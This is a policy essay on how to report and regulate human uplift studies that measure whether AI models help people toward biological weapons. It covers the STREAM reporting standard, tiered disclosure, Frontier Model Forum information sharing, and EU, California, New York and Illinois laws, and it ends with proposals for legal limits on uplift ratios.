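Scoring rules vary more in how sensitive they are. Active Site's trial tested ordinary laboratory work, so its pass marks revealed little. A rubric for a plan to acquire a biological weapon reveals much more, because it lists what a good plan contains and which errors would ruin it. Readers still need to know something about the rubric, since changing it can alter the measured uplift, as seems to have happened with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A company could safely publish the number of items, the weight of each broad category, the graders' qualifications and how often they agreed, and announce any changes to the rubric. Evaluators who want to mark other plans on the same scale need the full rubric, which the company could give them in confidence.

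To repeat a study, another team needs its task materials, which include the instructions, reading lists and inventory of supplies. If the task is realistic, these materials may identify a dangerous agent or show which route to a weapon experts fear most. Even harmless materials lose their value for later studies once they are widely known, so a team should publish them only when it retires the task.

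A redacted example can show readers how hard a sensitive task is. McCaslin and colleagues invented one to demonstrate, blacking out the pathogen, the property to be enhanced and the steps of the answer. Readers can still see that the answer must include genetic targets, a detailed laboratory procedure and a way to check the result, and that the question is of about average difficulty for the test.

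Transcripts of participants' conversations with a model are the most dangerous part of a study. They may contain answers from a model without safeguards, the follow-up questions that improved those answers, and personal information. But they are very useful to other researchers, as SecureBio and RAND's work on the Active Site transcripts showed.

Publishing redacted transcripts would be slow. Active Site's participants with AI access each sent about 23 prompts a day, or roughly 65,000 in total if all 77 attended the average of 37 sessions. A specialist who spent one minute on each exchange would need about 1,100 hours, and might still miss passages that are dangerous only in combination. It would be better to let a few vetted researchers read the originals on secure computers, and to publish only summary statistics, such as prompts per person, the share of requests the model refused, and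 how often it made each kind of mistake.

### Reporting standards

STREAM (A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports) is the most detailed standard for reporting tests of dangerous abilities. McCaslin and colleagues wrote it with advice from 23 experts in government, universities, civil society and AI companies. Version 1 has 28 criteria for chemical and biological benchmarks. They cover the threat a test is relevant to, how its designers built and graded it, how testers drew out the model's full ability, the model's scores, the human or other baseline, and how the company interpreted the results.

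For each criterion, a report gets one point if it includes all or most of the information, half a point if it includes the specified minimum, and no points otherwise. The criteria concern only the quality of reporting. A company could run a bad test and still get full marks by describing it honestly, so a high score does not mean that a model is safe.

STREAM also accounts for information hazards. A company doesn't lose marks for leaving out a sensitive detail if it gives the detail to an independent body, such as a government institute, and that body provides a statement about it for the report. The statement should explain what the body read and whether the missing details would change the conclusion, because merely confirming that it received some files would tell readers very little.

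In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied the criteria to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They used 23 criteria, apparently because they counted alternative versions of the same criterion once. At least one report fully met eight of these for at least one test, and at least partly met another eight. No report met the other seven. No report gave an example question, a full account of how testers had drawn out the model's ability, or a concrete description of results that would have overturned the company's conclusion.

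Individual tests met fewer criteria than this combined score suggests. Counting criteria met at least in part, no Anthropic test met more than 11 of 23, and no Google test met more than 5 of 19. One OpenAI test met 11 of 20, and another met 8 of 22.

Information hazards can't explain all the gaps, because companies omitted different things about the same test. Google reported confidence intervals for its result on the Virology Capabilities Test but no human expert score, while OpenAI and Anthropic did the reverse. If one company can safely publish a type of figure, its competitors need a reason other than safety to leave it out.

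Missing details about methods can also mislead readers. OpenAI tested o3 and its predecessor o1 on a version of the virology test with one correct answer per question, and reported that both scored 59%, which suggests no progress. But when SecureBio tested both models on the harder version it recommends, in which a model has to find every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

Reed and colleagues all helped to write STREAM, and some of the scoring required judgment. To reduce this problem, they had two people score most tests independently and asked the companies to comment. They chose three of the most detailed reports available at the time, so the industry as a whole was probably doing worse. All three reports came out before STREAM, and companies may have improved since.

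The scores say nothing about human uplift studies, which version 1 does not cover. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* describes STREAM as excluding such trials. That is true of the scored criteria, but McCaslin and colleagues added an appendix of provisional advice, partly based on interviews with people who had run them. They want a report on a human study to include:

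- how the team chose and designed the task, why it chose its measures, and whether it consulted specialists
- whom the participants were meant to represent, how the team recruited them, and their education and relevant experience
- how large an effect the study could detect
- which models participants used, whether safeguards were on, and what tools and training people received
- what the team did to prevent cheating and contamination, and any notable failures

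The last item covers secret use of AI and other problems, such as one participant contaminating equipment in a shared laboratory and ruining another's samples. The appendix also asks evaluators to state the limits of their task, and many interviewees were highly doubtful that written plans are a good substitute for realistic attacks.

Medicine has more mature standards. SPIRIT lists what researchers should put in a trial's protocol before they start, and CONSORT lists what they should report afterwards. A CONSORT report includes a diagram showing how many people joined each group, how many dropped out and how many were included in the final analysis. If a third of the control group left a study of AI because the work was too hard, readers would see that in the diagram.

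Both standards have versions for medical AI. CONSORT-AI adds 14 items, covering matters such as the software version and how people interacted with it. SPIRIT-AI calls for researchers to plan for model updates. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* still identifies gaps, because these standards were designed for a medical treatment that stays the same and a regulator that oversees the trial. They don't deal well with control participants who secretly use a chatbot. Researchers also need prompts, logs and technical settings to reproduce a result from a model that outsiders cannot download, and in a weapons study some of that material may be too dangerous to publish.

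For now, evaluators could use the CONSORT checklist for the ordinary parts of a trial, the STREAM appendix for the parts specific to AI, and STREAM's outside statement for anything they have to leave out. This would be little extra work for a team that has kept good records.

### A tiered report for one study

In its brief on biological evaluations, the Frontier Model Forum proposes tiered access, in which three groups of readers get different levels of detail. The public would get the research question, the general method, a profile of the participants, the main findings and the study's limits. Trusted networks of officials, researchers and developers would also get detailed threat models and analysis. Private datasets and specific weaknesses in a model would go only to those who need to act on them.

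The Forum is especially cautious about uplift studies. It would keep their detailed methods private or within trusted networks, but says reports should give the human baseline or participants' performance, which it thinks is unlikely to increase the danger. Its public tier does not explicitly include the number of participants or the time limit, but it should, since both are harmless to publish and readers need them.

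A hypothetical study shows how tiers could work. A company gives 200 science undergraduates four weeks in a laboratory to produce a harmless virus. Half have an unreleased model with its safeguards off, and the other half have only the internet. Of the 100 students with the model, 30 succeed, compared with 10 of the 100 without it, so U is 3 (95% confidence interval about 1.6 to 5.8). Nearly all of the gain comes from one of the task's eight steps. The table shows one way to divide the material among the tiers.

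| Part | Public | Other developers | Accredited researchers | Governments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result | Success rates, U and its interval | Also results for broad stages | Each participant's result at every step | Also what the result implies for a real attack |
| Conditions | Participants' background, four weeks, internet-only control group, safeguards off | Also training materials and monitoring rules | Also anonymised data on each person | Everything |
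| Scoring | Pass mark and agreement between graders | Full rules | Full rules and examples of marking | Everything |
| Task | General description and a redacted example | Instructions and inventory | Instructions and inventory | Also how the task relates to a dangerous virus |
| Transcripts | Counts of prompts, refusals and errors | Summary of the kinds of help and error | Originals, on secure computers only | Originals on request |

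Other developers get less than accredited researchers because they need only the task and scoring rules to run the same study on their own models. The researchers need the thousands of answers the unreleased model gave to check the explanation of the result, and they have no product to improve with them. Governments need to know which step the model made easier, because they may be able to make that step harder in other ways, such as by restricting a material.

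Someone would have to decide who counts as accredited. The UK's Office for National Statistics already trains and approves researchers to analyse confidential records in secure settings, and its staff check the results before releasing them. A government AI institute could do the same for transcripts. Each additional reader adds some risk of a leak. If each person with access had a 1% chance of leaking the material each year, the chance of at least one leak in a year would be about 10% with 10 readers and 39% with 50. It therefore makes sense to let only a small group read transcripts and to give more people access to the less dangerous data.

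The most questionable part of the Forum's proposal is that the tier can depend on the result. If a model has crossed a capability threshold, researchers might publish only an overall risk level and keep most of the rest private. This could protect dangerous details, but it would also make the public record look more reassuring than the full evidence. It might also fail to keep the result secret, because if companies normally publish a ratio when it is low, people will guess that a missing ratio is high.

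A company could avoid this by deciding what to publish before it collects any data and recording the decision in its preregistration. In the example, it would publish the success rates whether 12 or 30 people succeeded with the model. If it feared an exact figure might be too sensitive, it could commit to reporting a range instead, such as a ratio below 2, from 2 to 5, or above 5.

The Forum also reports that some experts want more openness when a company claims that a model lacks a dangerous ability. They have a good argument, because a company may use such a claim to justify weaker safeguards, and outsiders should be able to test it. This supports publishing more about reassuring studies but doesn't justify publishing less about alarming ones.

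### Sharing between developers

Competing companies would need a secure channel to share the information in the table's developers' column, and one already exists. In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed a voluntary agreement to share safety information. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists the participants as Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

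The agreement covers three kinds of information: weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks, which are ways of getting around a model's safeguards; threats, meaning attempts to break into or manipulate models; and "capabilities of concern", which include abilities related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and to cyberattacks. A company may use the information it receives only for nine safety and security purposes, including improving its evaluations.

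The published terms appear to allow companies to share uplift results, but do not require it. A study showing that a model helps novices make a weapon would fit the third category. A study that found no uplift fits less clearly, because it is evidence that a dangerous ability is absent. The Forum's examples of evaluations that shared information could improve include benchmarks and red-teaming, but not human uplift studies. According to a comment in the online discussion *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, the full agreement is not public, so the private text may be more specific.

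The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, a progress update from February 2026, reports that members have shared security weaknesses, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols. The Forum has also used its information-sharing agreement to produce guidance and test data on requests that could serve either legitimate or harmful purposes. These exchanges show that rivals can share sensitive material while protecting their intellectual property and complying with competition law, two common concerns about sharing. However, there is no public sign that members have exchanged uplift results.

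Uplift studies may be harder to share than jailbreaks. A company that learns of a new jailbreak can often test its own model and fix it the same day, so every member benefits quickly. An uplift result mostly concerns the model tested, and might embarrass the company that shares it. The study's methods would be more useful to other members, because reusing them could save another team months of work. In its brief on reporting tiers, the Forum raises the possibility that evaluators could share private test datasets through trusted networks like its own. Rubrics and laboratory tasks could be shared the same way.

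The agreement doesn't help people outside the six companies. The Forum plans to try sharing with other frontier developers first and is exploring how to share with governments. It warns that companies will share less if taking part exposes them to legal reporting duties. That concern is reasonable for early warnings and unconfirmed weaknesses, but less convincing for a finished study showing that a model gives novices substantial help with a weapon, because a government could act on that result in ways that competing companies cannot.

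The Forum could make the agreement more useful by explicitly including human uplift studies and asking members to share null results as well as alarming ones. It could also publish how many of these studies its members complete each year and how many remain unpublished. These counts would contain no information about how to build a weapon, and they would give a better estimate of how much is missing from the public record than interviews can.

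## Whether firms will do this without being required to

The Frontier Model Forum's agreement does not require its members to run human uplift studies, and neither do the main AI safety laws in Europe and the United States. Some of those laws require companies to assess their models, and Illinois will require annual audits from 2028.

### Arguments for and against a duty

People who would leave the decision to companies can point out that the methods are immature. Vaccaro and colleagues have a method for comparing safe and dangerous tasks. In their worked example, designing a protocol for making a harmless protein has an 88% chance of being a valid substitute for planning how to acquire dangerous biological materials. But they assumed values for the two main parameters, because nobody has collected the data needed to estimate them. If a legislature required this method now, companies would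 have to rely on assumed values.

Tests also go out of date. In early 2025 Anthropic relied on trials in which people wrote plans for acquiring a weapon, and by June 2026 its trials had specialists working on new chemical agents. If a law had prescribed the first kind of trial, companies would still have to pay for it, and some would probably do nothing more.

Requiring these studies could also create more work than qualified people can do. In 2025 the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee added annual outside audits to a draft of SB 53, the state's frontier AI law, but delayed them until 2030 to give the new AI auditing industry time to grow. The final law left them out. The shortage of qualified people would be worse for compulsory laboratory trials, since so few people have run one.

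The main argument for requiring these studies is that competition discourages developers from delaying a release to finish them. Suppose a new model would earn $100 million a month, and its developer delays its release by two months to finish a trial. The delay costs $200 million in revenue, about a hundred times what the Active Site trial cost. The developer may recover some of that later, but not from customers who have switched to a rival. If every developer had to wait, customers would have fewer newer models to switch to, so each developer would lose less by waiting.

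A law can partly answer both arguments by requiring companies to measure uplift but letting an agency choose and revise the test. It could also let companies finish the study after release if they keep the model on their own servers, which would remove most of the delay. Competition would still be a problem for open-weight models, because developers covered by the law would have to wait for the result before release, while some of their competitors are in countries where the law would not apply.

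### What the current laws require

The table covers the laws and the code that come closest to requiring these studies.

| Instrument | Start | Assessment of models | Outside evaluator | Human uplift study | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | Required | Not required | Not required | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
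| EU Code of Practice, Safety and Security chapter | Published July 2025 | Required of signatories | Usually required | One of several suggested methods | None of its own |
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Required, but the company chooses how | Not required | Not required | $1 million per violation |
| California SB 813 | January 2027, with criteria due by January 2028 | Not required | Optional | Not required | None for developers |
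| California AB 1405 | Auditors must register from January 2029 | Not required | Not required | Not required | Removal from the register and referral to the authorities |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | Required, but the company chooses how | Not required | Not required | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027, with audits from January 2028 | Required, but the company chooses how | Auditor of compliance | Not required | $1 million, then $3 million |

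The EU has the strictest rules on evaluation. Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing. The European Commission can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. Amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed the Act's separate rules on high-risk uses of AI.

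The Code of Practice gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply with the Act. Its Safety and Security chapter lists benchmarks, red-teaming, simulations and human uplift studies as possible evaluation methods. Signatories must bring in independent evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they have searched for qualified evaluators and found none. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the Code, xAI signed only this chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

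The phrase "state of the art" could matter more than the list of methods. If human studies become normal for assessing biological risks, the Commission could argue that a company relying only on benchmarks no longer meets the standard. The EU could then require such studies in practice without amending the Act. It could also impose a fine of 3% of revenue, which would be $600 million for a company with $20 billion in revenue.

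The American laws depend more on what companies promise. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a large developer must publish a framework describing how it sets capability thresholds, assesses its models against them and uses third parties. With each new model, it must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and disclose the results and how far outside evaluators were involved, though it could comply by disclosing that none were.

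A large developer must also follow its own framework, so a promise in it to run a human trial whenever a model passes a certain benchmark would be legally binding. That makes voluntary promises more reliable but gives companies a reason to promise less. A company can still change a promise by revising its framework, if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

These duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A smaller developer of an equally powerful model has to publish only basic facts, such as the model's release date and intended uses. A start-up could therefore release the weights of such a model without publishing a summary of any assessment of its dangers.

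SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk comes close to the idea of uplift. It includes "expert-level assistance" with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, but excludes information that people can find in much the same form from a source other than an AI model. A human uplift study also compares a model with other sources, but it measures how much better people do a task with the model's help. All the facts in a model's answer may be public, yet novices may succeed far more often when the model selects and explains them. A company might argue that the exclusion covers such a model even if a trial found a large uplift.

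New York's RAISE Act follows the same general approach, but its threshold for a catastrophic risk is 100 deaths or serious injuries, compared with 50 in California and Illinois (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Neither California nor New York requires independent audits (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a brief from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that the lack of audits leaves California dependent on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. This is a serious weakness for human studies, because an outsider can often rerun a benchmark on a public model but cannot check how many people took part in an unpublished trial.

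### What the Illinois audits could check

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, partly addresses this problem. It copies most of California's requirements and adds an annual independent audit for large developers, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later. The auditor and the company may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee may not depend on the result, but the company still chooses the auditor.

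The audit covers whether the company has complied with the law, not how dangerous its models are, so an auditor does not have to run a trial or even repeat a benchmark. But if a company's framework promises a human study, the auditor should check that the company ran it. The law also forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk and gives auditors the unredacted versions of published documents, so an auditor could compare a trial's public summary with the full results.

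Companies must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. A finding that a company had skipped a promised trial would embarrass it, and that may matter more than the fine. The highest penalty for a first violation is $1 million, the same as California's limit and about half the cost of the Active Site trial. A company that cared only about money might prefer the fine, especially if the trial would also delay a release.

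Illinois will divide the cost of running the system among large developers. A larger levy of this kind could pay for shared trials, although the law allows the state to charge only for administration. The law also does not count access for research or evaluation as deployment, so companies can let outsiders study an unreleased model without triggering the reporting duties.

Lawmakers estimate that Illinois, California and New York make up about 40% of the American AI market (Dougherty, 2026). Large developers will probably follow the three states' laws nationwide, since separate versions of a model for each state would make little sense. But the Trump administration strongly opposes state regulation of AI developers, as Levi and colleagues point out, and Congress could pass a law that overrides the states. Illinois will accept compliance with a federal law in place of its own only if the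 federal law includes equivalent audits.

### California's voluntary verifiers

California passed two further laws in September 2026, both about the people who check AI companies. SB 813 sets up a system to recognise "independent verification organisations" that have shown they can assess the risks of AI systems. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the law's author, calls it a voluntary framework. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), does not require any developer to hire a verifier.

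SB 813 could still help make human studies more common. By January 2028 a state agency must publish criteria for verifiers, after consulting working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing companies. Applicants to become verifiers must describe the methods they plan to use. The agency could favour applicants with experience of studies with human participants, which would give evaluators a reason to acquire it.

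AB 1405 will require anyone who conducts a covered AI audit to be on a public register from January 2029 and to meet standards of independence, according to the legislative summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). An earlier draft would have stopped auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final version forbids them only from seeking or accepting such a job during the audit. An auditor could therefore still go easy on a company in the hope of working there afterward.

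It is unclear whether a team running a human uplift study would have to register as an auditor. SB 813 defines a covered audit as a check on internal controls, processes or systems needed to comply with state law. If AB 1405 uses the same definition, an ordinary research trial would probably fall outside it, but a trial that a company commissioned to prove compliance might be covered. The agency should settle this early, because university teams may avoid the work if they think they have to register.

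### Promises that companies can change

Anthropic has run more published human studies than any other developer, so its record is a good test of voluntary practice. In its earlier Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor.

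This is direct evidence for the argument about competition, because even a company known for caution made a safety promise depend on its rivals. Anthropic did continue to study uplift, and published two more human trials in June 2026. But under the new policy, an alarming result may no longer be enough to stop the company's work if competitors are close behind.

In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. A company could do all three things without testing a model on people.

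The accord might still be useful if its auditors look at how companies decide whether a model is dangerous. An auditor who found that a company had relied on one saturated benchmark could recommend a human study. But companies would not have to follow the advice, and they have no legal duty to publish it.

### Whether liability would encourage studies

A company that expects to pay for the harm its model causes has a financial reason to find out how dangerous the model is. Legislators have considered using this incentive to encourage outside assessment. The original version of California's SB 813 would have protected companies from civil claims over harm caused by an AI model if a private body chosen by the attorney general had certified the model (California Senate Judiciary Committee, *SB 813 (McNerney)*, 2025).

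Full immunity would have given companies a strong reason to seek certification, but they would have preferred the most lenient certifier. Once certified, they would also have had less reason to act on dangers discovered later. Under the final law, if someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit performed to a recognised standard only counts as relevant evidence and does not decide the case.

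Even this limited benefit could discourage companies from running human studies. Reassuring results would help a company show that it had been careful, but alarming results could help someone suing it. Its lawyers might therefore advise against running a trial. Courts could counter this by treating failure to run an affordable and widely used test as a sign of carelessness, but human uplift studies are not yet common enough for that argument to be strong.

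The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a bill introduced in February 2026, would offer protection on easier terms. A developer would not be liable for critical harms it had not caused intentionally or recklessly, provided it had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. A company that can get this protection by publishing documents has little reason to pay for a trial, so a legislature that wants safety work in exchange for protection should specify the work it requires.

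### A legal limit on the uplift ratio

Vaccaro and colleagues want regulators to set uplift ratios above which a review becomes compulsory, and to require a review when a model shows a new kind of ability. Companies would then know the limit in advance and could not redefine "significant" help after seeing their results. Vaccaro and colleagues do not propose a number for the legal limit, and their figure of 5 is only an example for planning the size of a study.

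The published results show how hard it would be to choose a limit. None of the ratios listed reaches 5, so a limit of 5 would not have triggered a review of Claude Opus 4, the model for which Anthropic decided to apply stronger protections. A limit of 2 would have triggered a review of Opus 4 based on the weapons-planning task, where its ratio was 2.5, but not the virus task, where it was 1.82. Claude 3.7 Sonnet would have been above that limit on the planning task under the first rubric, but below it after the rubric changed.

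The choice of task can decide the outcome before anyone takes part, because a high success rate in the control group limits how large the ratio can be, as it did in the Los Alamos pilot. The table shows the maximum ratio (1 divided by the control group's success rate) for each task in the Active Site trial.

| Task | Success without AI | Observed ratio | Highest possible ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
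| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 78% | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Growing human cells | 55.3% | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| Assembling pieces of DNA | 18% | 0.9 | 5.6 |
| Producing a harmless virus | 12% | 1.5 | 8.3 |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 1.4 | 14.3 |

If the limit on the ratio were 2, a company that chose cell culture would almost certainly pass, even if its model made every novice succeed. Testing virus production instead could show whether the model exceeded the limit. Both are reasonable laboratory tasks, and a regulator who saw only the final ratio would not know that one of them was very unlikely to trigger a review.

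A company could also lower the ratio by giving the control group better tools. Suppose 60% of people succeed with a new model and 15% succeed with the internet alone, so U is 4. If the control group can also use last year's free AI model, and 40% of them succeed, U falls to 1.5. The definition in the California and Illinois laws would support a control group without AI, because it compares a model's information with what is available from other sources.

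The choice of participants matters as much. Suppose a model raises novices' success rate from 4% to 16% and biologists' from 40% to 72%. The ratio is 4 for novices and 1.8 for biologists, so if a ratio above 3 triggered a review, a company could avoid one by recruiting biologists. Yet the model would have added 32 successes per 100 biologists and only 12 per 100 novices. Most of the studies discussed by Paskov and colleagues recruited whoever was convenient, through partner organisations, social media or direct approaches, which would not be good enough for a legal test.

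### What a workable rule would fix in advance

The regulator should choose the tasks, or at least approve them, after a pilot with people working without AI. A limit of 5 can be reached only if fewer than 20% of the control group succeed, and a rate of about 10% would leave more room. The regulator should also keep some versions of each task secret and set the pass mark, the time limit, and the participants' level of education and experience.

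The rule would have to specify what the control group may use, including whether its members may post questions on forums or ask experts. It would also have to require a fixed version of the model, with its safeguards off and the software tools an attacker could realistically add.

Any rule has to set the number of participants and the standard of proof together. In the earlier hypothetical trial, 10% of the control group and 30% of the group with AI succeed. With 100 people in each group, the confidence interval for U runs from about 1.6 to 5.8; with 1,000 in each, it runs from about 2.4 to 3.7. If the legal limit is 2 and a review is compulsory only when the whole interval is above it, the company avoids a review by running the smaller trial.

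The opposite standard would reward better studies. A company would have to show that the whole interval was below the limit or face a review. With the same success rates and a limit of 5, a study with 100 people per group would be too small to clear the model, but one with about 170 would be large enough. Anthropic reasoned similarly about Claude Opus 4.

Companies should also have to register every trial before it starts and report all the results. If a model's true ratio is exactly at the limit, a single trial has about an even chance of giving a lower figure. A company that ran three trials and reported only the lowest figure would come in below the limit about seven times out of eight.

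The rule should have a second trigger based on the difference in success rates, because a ratio doesn't show how low the starting rate was. In the example with novices and biologists, a limit of 20 percentage points would catch the biologists' result, which the ratio trigger did not. An agency should be able to change the tasks and both limits every year, since a number written into a statute could outlast the test it was meant for.

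A limit on its own would also discourage companies from measuring uplift, because a company that never ran a study would never be found to exceed it. The simplest solution is to treat a model without a valid study as over the limit. Its developer could then accept the review and the stronger safeguards, or pay for a trial to show they were unnecessary. Companies that already apply those safeguards by default would lose little. A company that wanted to publish a powerful model's weights would have to run the trial first or go through the review.
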